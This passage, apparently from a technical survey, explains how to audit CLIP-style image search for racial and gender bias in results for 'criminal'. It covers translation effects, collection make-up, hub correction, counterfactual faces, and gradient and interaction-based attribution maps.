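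Changing a single word in the query can change the ranking substantially. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, searched the standardised portraits of the Chicago Face Database for "a photo of someone who lives in the state of ...", filling in each US state and the District of Columbia. The racial mix of CLIP's results followed the census fairly closely ($R^2$ = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit). The portraits don't show where anyone lives, so the state's name alone moved people up or down the ranking. Adding a city's name to "criminal" could presumably change the ranking in the same way.

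### The same query in other languages

Translating a query changes every word at once. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, with prompts translated by OpenAI's o3 model. Each CLIP model gives a photograph the same embedding whatever the language of the query, so any difference between languages must come from the translated text or how the model embeds it.

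The study reports a "skew", which is the difference between two groups' figures divided by the smaller figure. A skew of 0 means the figures are equal, and 2.58 means one is 3.58 times the other. The table gives the skew by race for crime labels on FairFace. The model is NLLB-CLIP, whose text encoder comes from Meta's translation system. The last column appears to give the share of all faces that received a crime label.

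| Language | Skew by race | Faces with a crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.13 | 8.2% |
| Xhosa | 0.49 | 40.5% |
| Slovenian | 1.25 | 0.6% |
| English | 2.58 | 12.8% |
| Turkish | 8.39 | 3.2% |
| Finnish | 17.27 | 1.1% |

The large Finnish skew is unreliable because it is a ratio based on small numbers. About 120 of the roughly 11,000 faces received a crime label in Finnish, spread over seven racial groups. Numbers this small can easily produce a huge ratio, though the Slovenian result shows that they don't always. The study defines skew in terms of average cosine similarities, but these could hardly differ eighteenfold between groups. The published figures more likely compare how often each group received the label.

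The study's own table doesn't support its conclusion that languages with grammatical gender consistently magnify bias. For the model M-CLIP, the gender skew for crime on FairFace is 0.12 in Spanish and 0.14 in French, but 0.87 in English and 1.27 in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. Some numbers are also labelled differently in the text and the tables. The 2.58 above, for example, is a race figure in the table but a gender figure in the text. The safest conclusion is that translation can change the outcome a great deal, so the results of an English audit may not hold in other languages.

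These were tests of classification. In a search, grammar could affect the results more directly, because a French speaker has to choose between "criminel" and "criminelle" and so may specify a gender without meaning to.

### The make-up of the collection

The results can also change while every score stays the same. Suppose a collection contains portraits of people from two groups, A and B. For "criminal", 4% of group A's pictures score above 0.27, and so do 2% of group B's. Here are three collections in which exactly 60 pictures pass that mark:

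| Pictures of A | Pictures of B | A in the top 60 | B in the top 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 20 | 40 |
| 1,250 | 500 | 50 | 10 |

In all three collections, a picture from group A is twice as likely as one from group B to reach the top 60, but group A's share of the results ranges from a third to five sixths. Someone who saw only the results from the collection with 500 pictures from group A and 2,000 from group B would think the model linked crime with group B. Dividing each group's number of results by its number of pictures separates the model's effect from the collection's. Outsiders can rarely do this because they don't know what a service has indexed.

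Kong and colleagues observed both effects in a search for "engineer". CLIP gave higher scores to pictures of men, which is a bias in the model. They used an existing method to remove the parts of the embeddings most closely tied to gender, which brought the correlation between score and gender close to zero. Most of the top results still showed men because most of the pictures in the collection were of men.

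The same test was then repeated on 45 occupations, using pictures from Google's image search. Among CLIP's top 100 results, the gap between the numbers of men and women averaged 62, or 81 of one and 19 of the other. Removing the gender-related parts of the embeddings reduced the average gap to 38.

The paper's own method leaves the embeddings unchanged and changes how the system picks from the ranking. A classifier, or CLIP itself, first predicts the gender of the person in each picture. The system then takes the highest-scoring picture of a man and the highest-scoring picture of a woman as a pair, then the next two, and so on. A picture with no visible gender goes ahead of a pair if it scores higher than the pair's average. In the best version that relied on predicted gender, the gap fell to about 6, but the share of relevant pictures reaching the top 100 also fell, from 58.3% to 46.1%.

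### Equal or proportional?

Kong and colleagues aim for equal representation, meaning the same number of results from each group. The alternative is proportional representation, in which each group's share of the results matches its share of the collection. They reject it because whoever assembled the collection may have done so in a biased way. That is a good reason for "engineer", where people benefit from being shown. For "criminal" the choice works out differently, as the invented collection with 500 pictures of group A and 2,000 of group B shows:

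| Rule for the 60 results | A | B | Chance for a picture of A | Chance for a picture of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20 | 40 | 4% | 2% |
| Equal representation | 30 | 30 | 6% | 1.5% |
| Proportional representation | 12 | 48 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Equal representation makes a person from the smaller group four times as likely as anyone else to appear under the word "criminal", which is worse than leaving the ranking alone. Proportional representation gives everyone the same risk, so it is the fairer rule for an insulting word if the results have to include ordinary portraits at all.

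### Pictures that come up for everything

A portrait may rank high for "criminal" because it ranks high for almost every query. Researchers call such an item a hub. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work on high-dimensional data, in which a few points repeatedly appear among other points' nearest neighbours. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so image search is prone to the same problem.

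Hubs also occur in models older than CLIP. In a test with captions and photographs from COCO, *A Strong and Robust Baseline for Text-Image Matching* (2019) found one item that was the closest match for 51 queries. COCO has about five captions per photograph, so most of those matches had to be wrong. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found the same pattern in several video search models, which returned a few videos extremely often and others never. *Balance Act* (2023) measured it in CLIP and other models. In one test, *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted 937 items that CLIP hardly ever retrieved, and further training reduced that number to 121.

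One can check whether a portrait is a hub by running a few thousand unrelated queries, such as "wedding cake", "man on a ladder" and "tax return", and counting how often it reaches the top 50. In a collection of 10,000 pictures, the average picture would reach the top 50 for one query in 200. A portrait that does so for one query in ten could appear under "criminal" without any special link to crime.

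A search system can also correct for hubs. The one that Zhao and colleagues built for Xiaohongshu uses cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which lowers the score of any item that lies close to many queries. The system keeps a bank of reference queries and finds the $k$ of them, here ten, that score highest with picture $v$. With $N_k(v)$ for those queries, the corrected score for a new query $q$ is

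$$\tilde s(q,v)=s(q,v)-\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{q'\in N_k(v)}s(q',v)$$

The system takes a picture's score for the query and subtracts half its average score with the ten reference queries it matches best. Suppose a portrait scores 0.28 for "criminal" and averages 0.32 with its ten reference queries, while a picture of an arrest scores 0.27 and averages 0.28. The corrected scores are 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12 for the portrait and 0.27 − 0.14 = 0.13 for the arrest, so the arrest moves ahead. The system can compute the amount to subtract in advance, and it corrects only the 500 best candidates.

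In a test at Xiaohongshu on 1.9 million posts, the share of queries whose first result fully met the request rose only slightly, from 68.54% to 68.84%. Those queries combined a picture with text, so the gain might differ for text alone.

The correction is more useful as a test for someone investigating a result. If a portrait drops far down the list, it probably ranked high because it is close to queries in general, while one that stays near the top for "criminal" has a more specific link with the word. The test only works if the reference queries cover many subjects, because a bank full of crime queries would also push down genuine pictures of crime.

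### Changing the face and nothing else

To learn which features of a portrait match "criminal", a tester has to change the portrait. Audits of ordinary photographs can't isolate the effect of race, because many other things vary with it. Hausladen and colleagues give a similar example for age: if younger people smile more in photographs, and CLIP scores smiling faces as warmer, an audit will overstate the effect of youth on CLIP's warmth scores. FairFace has labels for age, gender and race, but not for expression, lighting or pose, so an audit that relies on its labels can't correct for those differences.

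Counterfactual images avoid this by changing one feature at a time. Hausladen and colleagues used a set they call CausalFace, which other researchers had made with an image generator. It starts from 100 invented people. Each has six versions, covering three races (Asian, Black and White) and two genders, with clothing, background and facial proportions kept as similar as possible. Each version comes in 30 variants, for a total of 18,000 pictures: the original, nine other ages, nine other degrees of smiling, seven kinds of lighting and four head positions. Nine people rated each picture on each feature to check that the changes had worked.

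They compared the pictures with words that psychologists use to study first impressions, which include "threatening", "dishonest" and "untrustworthy" but not "criminal". To measure how much a feature mattered, they took pairs of pictures that differed only in that feature and calculated how much the scores differed, after subtracting the neutral score.

Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The largest differences were between invented people of the same race and gender. This suggests that when a search for "criminal" returns a particular man, the details of his picture may matter more than his race or gender, even when race and gender have a real effect on average.

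A broader smile lowered men's scores for the group of words that includes "threatening" and "dishonest", but raised those of Asian and Black women. For words about competence, the Black women's faces that smiled least had the lowest scores of any group, and the ones that smiled most had the highest.

Controlling for expression and lighting didn't eliminate the average differences between groups. Hausladen and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, using much the same formula as the association score. A negative effect size means women scored higher than men.

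| Comparison | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Asian and White | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Men and women | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.36 |

UTKFace, like FairFace, consists of ordinary photographs. The racial differences are similar in all three sets, so uncontrolled lighting and expression probably don't account for most of them. But the scores are averaged over flattering and unflattering words alike, without subtracting the neutral score, so the differences may largely reflect CLIP matching some groups' faces more closely with any phrase about a person. Ordinary photographs did hide finer detail, such as how Black women's scores changed with age.

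### A test on whole scenes

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, made pictures of people at work instead of cropped faces. They wrote captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" for 260 occupations and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce all the pictures in each occupation's set together, so that the scenes would match. They generated 5.4 million pictures and kept 170,832 after filtering. In a hand-checked sample of the filtered pictures, 97.5% matched their captions.

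For each occupation, they searched its pictures with a phrase that named neither race nor gender, such as "a construction worker". Six races and two genders make 12 groups, and they looked at the top 12 results, so an even result would include one picture from each group. Their measure, MaxSkew, is the natural logarithm of the most common group's share divided by the share it should have:

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_{g}\,\ln\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the results}}{1/12}$$

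On the occupations Howard and colleagues set aside for testing, CLIP's skew averaged 1.02, or 2.8 times the fair share, and that of another model, ALIP, averaged 1.40. They call the skew in all six models they tested significant.

For CLIP, that claim is weaker than it looks. With only 12 results for 12 groups, a random draw would almost never include each group exactly once. Drawing 12 pictures at random from a large, balanced collection would also give an average MaxSkew of about 1.02. This comparison is rough, because near-identical pictures tend to rank close together, which could make the results more even than random draws. CLIP returned no Black women among its 12 doctors, but a random draw would leave out any given group about 35% of the time. ALIP's figure is well above what chance would produce. For CLIP, a longer list of results or a direct comparison of scores within each matched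 set would be a better test.

### Crime words and matched faces

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, October 2026) made such a comparison with crime words, though not in a search engine. It tested SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of a picture a phrase refers to. The researchers arranged pictures of people, many from Howard and colleagues' matched sets, in grids of four and rotated each grid so that every person appeared in every position. The phrases included "the criminal" and "the thief", which fitted nobody in the grid, but SteerViT has to highlight something, just as a top-k search has to return something.

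With the matched sets, the model picked out the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 17.2). Occupation words are the baseline because they already favoured the Black person to some extent. The gap was 4.7 points with FairFace portraits and 2.6 points in real photographs of several people. It was 4.3 points in a version of SteerViT built on SigLIP 2's image encoder.

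This is good evidence that perceived race alone can change how a model responds to crime words. Four other models that locate things in pictures showed gaps between −1.0 and +0.6 points, so the effect isn't inevitable. The result also doesn't show how SigLIP 2 would rank portraits for "criminal", because SteerViT uses a different text encoder and extra layers, and it compares people within one picture instead of ranking separate pictures. Nobody appears to have published a ranking test for "criminal" with matched faces, although the pictures for one already exist.

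### What an edit changes by accident

Counterfactual images can differ in more than the attribute being edited. In CausalFace, the backgrounds are on average lightest behind the Asian faces and darkest behind the White ones. Brightness differs by only about 4% between men's and women's pictures, but this matters in a test where lighting has as much effect as age. Howard and colleagues warn that changing "Hispanic female" to "Asian male" in a caption can alter the background too. They also discarded sets in which CLIP couldn't detect the intended race or gender, so the remaining pictures may show these more plainly than ordinary photographs do.

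Newer image editors can add details that the user didn't ask for. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked models from Google and OpenAI to make faces look "gay" or "straight". In early trials the models sometimes added a romantic partner, a rainbow pin or a flag, so the researchers forbade these in the instructions. If a tester asks an editor to change a person's race and it also changes their clothes, the tester could attribute a change in rank to race when the clothes caused it.

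One remedy is to edit only the face in real photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) instructed the editor to keep the background, camera angle, pose, clothing, expression, approximate age and photographic style. The editor may not follow the instruction fully, so it makes sense to add a control in which it redraws the face without changing the apparent race. If this changes the score for "criminal" as much as changing the race did, the editing itself is responsible.

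### Words inside the picture

CLIP also responds to writing in an image. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Many pictures on the web contain the same words as their captions, so learning to recognise writing helps a model match pictures to captions.

A picture may rank high for "criminal" because of writing in it, such as a police department's name on a mugshot board, a headline across a news picture or the title on a film poster. A tester can paint over the words and score the picture again. If it drops from 5th place to 500th, the writing explains its high rank, and no theory about the face of the person pictured is needed. The tester can also print "criminal" on a picture of a garden and see how far it climbs. Both tests need a control, because any edit can change a score. Painting over an equally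 large patch without words shows the effect of the paint, and printing "bicycle" on the garden shows the effect of adding any word.

### Which stage of the system did it?

All these tests are easiest to interpret when the tester can see the model's scores. A deployed service shows only the final page, after an index, a reranker and perhaps a filter have done their work. Its engineers can save the list of candidates after each stage and look for the point where a picture enters, jumps or disappears:

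| What the saved lists show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The portrait is near the top by cosine similarity alone | A learned association in the encoders, or a hub |
| The portrait enters only when the system adds caption matches | Text that somebody wrote beside it |
| The portrait is 40th before the reranker and 2nd after it | The reranker, or the user data behind it |
| A better match has a high score but isn't among the candidates | The approximate index |
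| The portrait disappears just before the page appears | A filter or rule |

Replacing one stage at a time gives similar information. Zhao and colleagues tested their system at Xiaohongshu in two versions. Most of the 28% rise in clicks on the first four results came from the later stages, where a new reranker and a model that predicts what the user wants together accounted for 21.65 points. The new first-pass search added the rest. The same design could also measure how many ordinary portraits appear for "criminal".

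Outsiders can sometimes detect a rule without seeing any saved lists. In 2015 a software developer found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label, as it later confirmed. When *Wired* tested the service in 2018 with tens of thousands of pictures, many of them of animals, it found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey". A learned association rarely produces an empty page, because some picture always scores highest. A service that recognises many animals but finds nothing for a few sensitive words therefore almost certainly has a rule about those words.

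The same test would work for "criminal". If a service returns nothing for that word but plenty of portraits for "crook" or "felon", somebody has probably put "criminal" on a blocklist. Blocking the word protects people from one query but doesn't change the encoders, so the association can come up again through a synonym, another language or another product built on the same model. It also has no effect on other models, such as SteerViT, in which "the monkey" still picked out the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often than "the dog" did.

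## Which parts of the image and the query raised the score?

Attribution to the input divides the score among all the patches of the image and all the words of the query. The result is usually a heat map, a copy of the picture in which warm colours mark the patches that raised the score most. Because attribution covers the whole input, it can point to a cause that nobody suspected, such as the backdrop. Editing the picture and searching again tests only the changes that someone thought to make.

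### Heat maps for one score

The simplest method is occlusion, such as the grey-square test described earlier. RISE, a well-known version, covers many random combinations of regions and averages the results. It works on any model but is slow. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed RISE at 6.2 seconds per picture, compared with less than 0.02 seconds for its own method, and found that RISE's maps explained CLIP poorly.

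Their method, Grad-ECLIP, uses gradients. A gradient measures how much the score would change if one number inside the model changed slightly. In the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, the position that collects a summary of the picture receives a list of numbers from every patch. Grad-ECLIP gives patch $i$ the value

$$H_i=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is the $c$-th number from the patch, $w_c$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the $c$-th number that the summary position receives, and $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly the summary position draws on the patch. CLIP's attention weights fall almost entirely on a few patches, so Grad-ECLIP uses a scale for $\lambda_i$ that spreads the weight more evenly. It assigns zero to patches that lowered the score. The same calculation in the text encoder gives a value for each word.

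To test the maps, the researchers deleted pixels from 50,000 ImageNet pictures, starting with the most highlighted, and measured CLIP's accuracy as it fell. Accuracy averaged 24.6% during the deletions, compared with 28.5% for the next best method (lower is better). The most highlighted point lay on the named object in 89% of pictures, compared with 58% for the next best method. The researchers also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. The participants were right 67.6% of the time without heat maps and 80.0% with them. Everybody did the task without maps first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 fits only a one-sided test.

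A heat map that takes less computation can be badly misleading. It treats each patch's numbers as if they were the embedding of a whole picture and computes their cosine similarity with the query. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this on 26 CLIP-like models, using photographs in which the object's outline was known. With one of OpenAI's CLIP models, the object's patches scored higher on average than the background in only 2.0% of pictures. The highest figure was 22.5%, for a SigLIP model that the researchers trained themselves. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, saw the same reversal and suggest that CLIP may use empty patches to store information about the rest of the picture. Schaffer and colleagues argue that the reversal isn't a fault, and prove that a toy transformer can carry out the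 same classification rule perfectly with either a normal or a reversed map.

For a portrait returned for "criminal", such a map would probably highlight the plain grey backdrop. It would probably highlight the backdrop for "dentist" too, so the map is weak evidence that mugshot backdrops matter, though anyone who already suspected this would take it as confirmation.

### Why one number per patch is not enough

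All these maps are first-order, meaning that they give each patch or word a single number. CLIP's score is the product of two embeddings, so a patch contributes only in combination with the text. Take the query "a man beside a car" and suppose that two invented models divide their scores like this:

| Region | Model A: "man" | Model A: "car" | Model B: "man" | Model B: "car" | Region's total in either model |
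|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The car | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

Model A matches each word to the right region, while model B swaps them. A first-order map of the image shows only the totals in the last column, and a first-order map of the query shows 0.12 for each word, so the two models look identical. To tell them apart, we need the entry for each region-word pair.

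### From the score to a table of pairs

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived a way to compute such a table for a real model. Write $a$ for the image, $b$ for the text, and $g(a)$ and $h(b)$ for their embeddings, scaled to length one. The score is

$$f(a,b)=g(a)\cdot h(b)$$

An attribution needs something to compare the input with. For the image they use a black picture, $r_a$, and for the text a row of padding tokens, $r_b$, which are meaningless placeholders. They subtract the scores that involve only one real input and add back the score of the two blanks, which would otherwise have been subtracted twice. Because the score is a dot product, the result factorises:

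$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=[g(a)-g(r_a)]\cdot[h(b)-h(r_b)]$$

Each bracket is the change in an embedding as a blank input turns into the real one. The next step divides that change among the parts of the input. Imagine the black picture brightening gradually into the portrait. At each stage, the Jacobian, a table of gradients, records how strongly every number in the embedding responds to every number in the input. Averaging these tables along the way gives the integrated Jacobian:

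$$J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Multiplying each average response by the total change in that input, and adding up, recovers the whole change in the embedding: $g_k(a)-g_k(r_a)=\sum_i (a-r_a)_i\,J^a_{ki}$. The same holds for the text. Putting both sums into the product gives one entry for each pair of an image input $i$ and a text input $j$:

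$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

The entries add up exactly to the four-part expression, apart from rounding in the averages, which Moeller and colleagues compute in 50 steps. If the three scores that involve a blank input are close to zero, the entries also add up to approximately the score itself. The derivation requires that neither encoder has access to the other's input, so it doesn't apply to a reranker that processes the query and image together. It should apply to Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which embeds them separately, although there seems to be no published test of this.

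The assumption about the blanks should be checked for CLIP, because its scores tend to be bunched together. Suppose a portrait scores 0.27 for "criminal" and 0.18 for the blank text, while the black picture scores 0.19 for "criminal" and 0.17 for the blank text. The table adds up to 0.27 − 0.19 − 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.07, only about a quarter of the portrait's score. The black picture's 0.19 is the same whichever picture is being scored, so it can't affect the ranking, but the portrait's 0.18 can, because a portrait that scores high even for a blank text has an advantage in every search, much like a hub.

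Attributing a score to raw pixels takes a great deal of computation, so as a second compromise Moeller and colleagues start from a late layer of each encoder and add up the entries for each patch and each word. By that layer, the encoder has mixed information between positions several times. An entry for the patch at a man's chin may therefore include information from elsewhere in the picture.

### Do the pairs match real objects?

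Moeller and colleagues checked the tables against photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects. For each object mentioned in a caption, they added up the entries for the words that name it and found the image patch with the highest total. With OpenAI's CLIP and about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, that patch fell inside the object's box 79.0% of the time, and a median of 72.3% of the positive attribution lay inside the box. The corresponding figures were 54.6% and 38.6% for the best competing method, and 21.4% and 18.1% for multiplying the final embeddings of patches and words directly, without gradients. The low figures for direct multiplication are what one might expect from the results of Schaffer and colleagues.

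They also deleted image patches in order of attribution. The score fell much faster with their method than with the four rival methods, which did hardly better than deleting patches at random and sometimes did worse.

The entries can be negative. When two different objects appeared in both the picture and the caption, the entries linking a word to the wrong object were negative in 65.6% of cases, and those linking it to the right object were positive in 97.1%. So CLIP often lowers a score for a mismatch, and a heat map that shows only positive values omits this.

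Results varied widely between models and objects. For an open copy of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of web images, the top patch fell in the right box 63.3% of the time, and 83.2% after further training on COCO. Before the further training, an average of 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the box, but only 7% for "snowboard". A low figure could mean that the model hasn't learned what a snowboard looks like or that the method fails to show what the model has learned. The box test can't distinguish between these explanations, but the improvement after training suggests that the model often hadn't learned the object.

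Moeller and colleagues then sorted roughly 200 failures for each of three models into five types:

- scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields
- attribution that spills over the edge of the box
- objects that are partly hidden or outside the frame
- real misidentifications
- difficult or unusual scenes

The first type made up about half of the failures in every model. Pictures of crime contain many things that appear together, such as handcuffs, uniforms, police cars and orange overalls, so a map for "handcuffs" might well highlight the officer's uniform. The test can't be applied to "criminal", because there is no correct place to draw the box.

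### Hiding patches and words together

Other methods come from game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its members. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) treats image patches and query words as the players and the score as the winnings. Its method, FIxLIP, hides random selections of patches and words and records the score each time.

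Suppose an image has a patch showing handcuffs and the query includes the word "handcuffs". The score is 0.30 with both visible, 0.22 with only the patch, 0.21 with only the word and 0.20 with neither. The patch alone adds 0.02 and the word alone adds 0.01, but together they add 0.10. The remaining 0.07 is the interaction the method looks for. This calculation follows the four-term pattern that Moeller and colleagues start from, applied to one patch and one word.

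In a real picture the answer depends on what else is hidden, so FIxLIP fits a simple formula to all the recorded scores. For a set $M$ of visible patches and words, the formula predicts the score as

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

where $e_0$ is a constant, $e_i$ is the effect of one patch or word, and $e_{ij}$ is the interaction of a pair. Each patch and word stays visible with probability $p$. A picture with most of its patches missing looks like nothing in the training data, so a higher $p$ keeps the test closer to normal use.

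The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of patches and tokens, and a picture of 196 patches with a text of 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs. A dual encoder lets Baniecki and colleagues save time by embedding the masked pictures and masked texts separately and then scoring every combination, so a thousand of each gives a million scores. They used about two million scores per explanation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a method that gets better results than the original fitting method with budgets of 1,000 to 100,000.

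To compare methods, Baniecki and colleagues put four ImageNet pictures into a grid and gave CLIP a text naming one to four of the objects. The table shows the share of the attribution that was correct, which is 0.25 for guessing. Attribution is correct when it is positive between a word and the picture it names, or negative between a word and another picture.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 | 3 | 4 |
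|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (first-order) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

When the text contains four names, the first-order map is almost useless for telling which word goes with which picture. The method of Moeller and colleagues does best with several objects, because it computes only the links between words and patches. FIxLIP did better when the researchers deleted patches and words and compared the predicted effect with the real one. They attribute this to the fact that FIxLIP also includes the effects of single patches and words, and of pairs within the picture or within the text, which the other method leaves out. Those omitted effects may be the most interesting ones for a portrait that comes up in every search.

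In one of their examples, the strongest interaction was between "doll" in the text and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". This interaction showed that CLIP was responding to a few letters, which could not be seen from the overall score.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, extended first-order maps by redrawing the map with different words hidden and measuring how much each word changes each patch's value. With four objects named, this raised Grad-ECLIP's result from 0.25 to 0.84 on CLIP and from 0.25 to 0.80 on MetaCLIP 2, a newer and much larger model. They also adapted such maps to SigLIP 2. Pair-based maps seem to work at least as well on SigLIP 2 as on CLIP. In the 2025 grid test, FIxLIP scored 0.89 to 0.90 on SigLIP 2 and 0.81 to 0.85 on a CLIP model of the same size.

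### Comparison with where people look

The box tests use words that name visible things. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) studied a case in which the thing is not named. In a well-known 1999 experiment, people looked at a drawing of a boy with a cake and some toys while listening to a sentence. They tended to look at the cake before it was mentioned when they heard "The boy will eat", but did not favour it when they heard "The boy will move".

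Shankar and colleagues ran the original 18 drawings through four CLIP models and used Moeller and colleagues' method to add up the attributions word by word. They measured the share of attribution on the target, such as the cake, minus the average for the other objects. Before the sentence named the target, a verb like "eat" raised this measure by 0.267 more than a verb like "move" (p < 0.001). Once the sentence named the target, the gap between the verbs shrank to 0.033, which is indistinguishable from zero. People's eye movements had shown the same pattern.

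The researchers recorded no new eye movements and compared only the general pattern of the maps with human gaze. They also left out a fifth model because its maps made no sense: the target got negative attribution as soon as the verb appeared. The match with human gaze makes the maps more plausible, but it doesn't prove that they are faithful, because people and CLIP could focus on the same cake for different reasons.

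The most useful finding for understanding "criminal" is that the word "eat" highlights a cake. Shankar and colleagues point out that CLIP may have learned this association from captions in which the two appear together. "Criminal" also names no visible thing, so it can highlight parts of a portrait only by association.

### A query with only one word to divide

The advantage of working with pairs depends on the query having several meaningful words. "A photo of a criminal" has one, "criminal", plus "photo" and function words, so nearly all the interesting entries in the table are in a single column, which is an ordinary heat map. Accordingly, the gap between methods in the grid test is much smaller with one object than with four.

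The heat map for "criminal" may also look much like the one for "person". Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-ECLIP's map for a phrase is close to the sum of the maps for its words. If one word doesn't fit the picture, the map highlights what matches the rest of the phrase. For example, the map for "white horse" highlighted the horses in a picture with no white horse. A criminal is a person, so a map of a portrait for "criminal" could highlight the face merely because it shows a person. *CASE* (2025) reports a similar problem in image classifiers. Most of the five common heat-map methods it tested failed to distinguish between competing labels for the same picture, even when the labels had very different meanings.

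### Why "criminal" and not just "person"?

A better question is why a portrait scores higher for "a photo of a criminal" than for "a photo of a person". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) put the general form as "Why P, rather than Q?" and drew heat maps for it. In a dual encoder the mathematics is especially simple, because both queries meet the same image embedding:

$$\Delta(a)=g(a)\cdot h(\text{criminal})-g(a)\cdot h(\text{person})=g(a)\cdot[h(\text{criminal})-h(\text{person})]$$

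Hausladen and colleagues used the same subtraction to remove a face's head start. The difference between the two query embeddings acts as a query of its own, and the integrated Jacobian can divide its score among the image inputs:

$$D_i=(a-r_a)_i\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,[h_k(\text{criminal})-h_k(\text{person})],\qquad \sum_i D_i=\Delta(a)-\Delta(r_a)$$

The blank text no longer appears, and the only remaining term from the blanks is $\Delta(r_a)$, the difference for the black picture, which is the same for every portrait. So this version doesn't need the doubtful assumption that blank inputs score zero. Grad-ECLIP can also use the combined query, provided that the subtraction comes before the step that discards negative values.

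Here is an invented portrait, with figures for how much each region adds to the score compared with a black picture:

| Region | "Criminal" | "Person" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Clothes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Backdrop | 0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.02 |

The whole advantage of "criminal" over "person" comes from the backdrop. An ordinary heat map for "criminal" would still be brightest on the face, even though the face fits "person" better. The two separate columns are worth keeping because a difference can arise from either of them. Two thirds of the backdrop's 0.03 comes from fitting "criminal" and the rest from fitting "person" badly. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) similarly splits its scores for image classifiers into an effect on the target label and an effect on the alternative.

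The answer depends on which text the query is compared with. If the comparison is "a photo of a man", the features that make the picture look male would mostly cancel out. If it is "a photo of a police officer", the map would probably highlight the missing uniform. A tester should therefore choose the comparison before seeing any maps, or report several comparisons. The map also leaves out the head start, which still counts in the ranking. No published study appears to have drawn contrastive maps for crime words on portraits, although everything needed to do so is available.

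### What a highlighted face leaves open

Suppose the contrastive map highlights the face. Skin tone, expression, a beard, a scar, the lighting and the camera angle all affect the same patches. The map gives only one number for each patch, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. CLIP models commonly cut a picture into 49 or 196 patches, but even a map with a value for each pixel would mix skin tone with lighting, since both determine the pixel's colour.

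Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem with a photograph of a banana. The map for "banana" highlighted the fruit, which could have been because of its yellow colour or its curved shape. In a pencil sketch, the map followed the curve. In a coloured drawing, it highlighted the yellow area and not the black outline. They inferred from the three maps together that CLIP gives colour more weight than shape when colour is present, a conclusion that no single map could have supported.

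Heat maps are poorly suited to showing features that belong to the whole image. Black-and-white film, security-camera grain and the tight framing of a mugshot affect every patch a little, so a heat map may spread their effect thinly over the picture or assign it to whatever is in the middle. The effect of something missing is just as hard to show. If a portrait scores higher because the man isn't smiling, the map may highlight his mouth, and a viewer could easily conclude that something about the mouth looks criminal.

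A highlighted face is therefore weak evidence of racial bias, and a highlighted backdrop doesn't rule it out, because late layers mix information between patches. The map is more useful for choosing what to edit. If the contrastive map is brightest around the jaw, the tester can remove the beard without changing the skin tone or lighting, and see whether the score for "criminal" falls more than the score for "person".

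## Which concepts link the word to the image?

Concept decomposition is meant to separate features that a heat map combines, such as a man's beard and his skin tone. It rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions that people can name, so the score splits into one contribution per concept instead of one per patch.

### Giving the axes names

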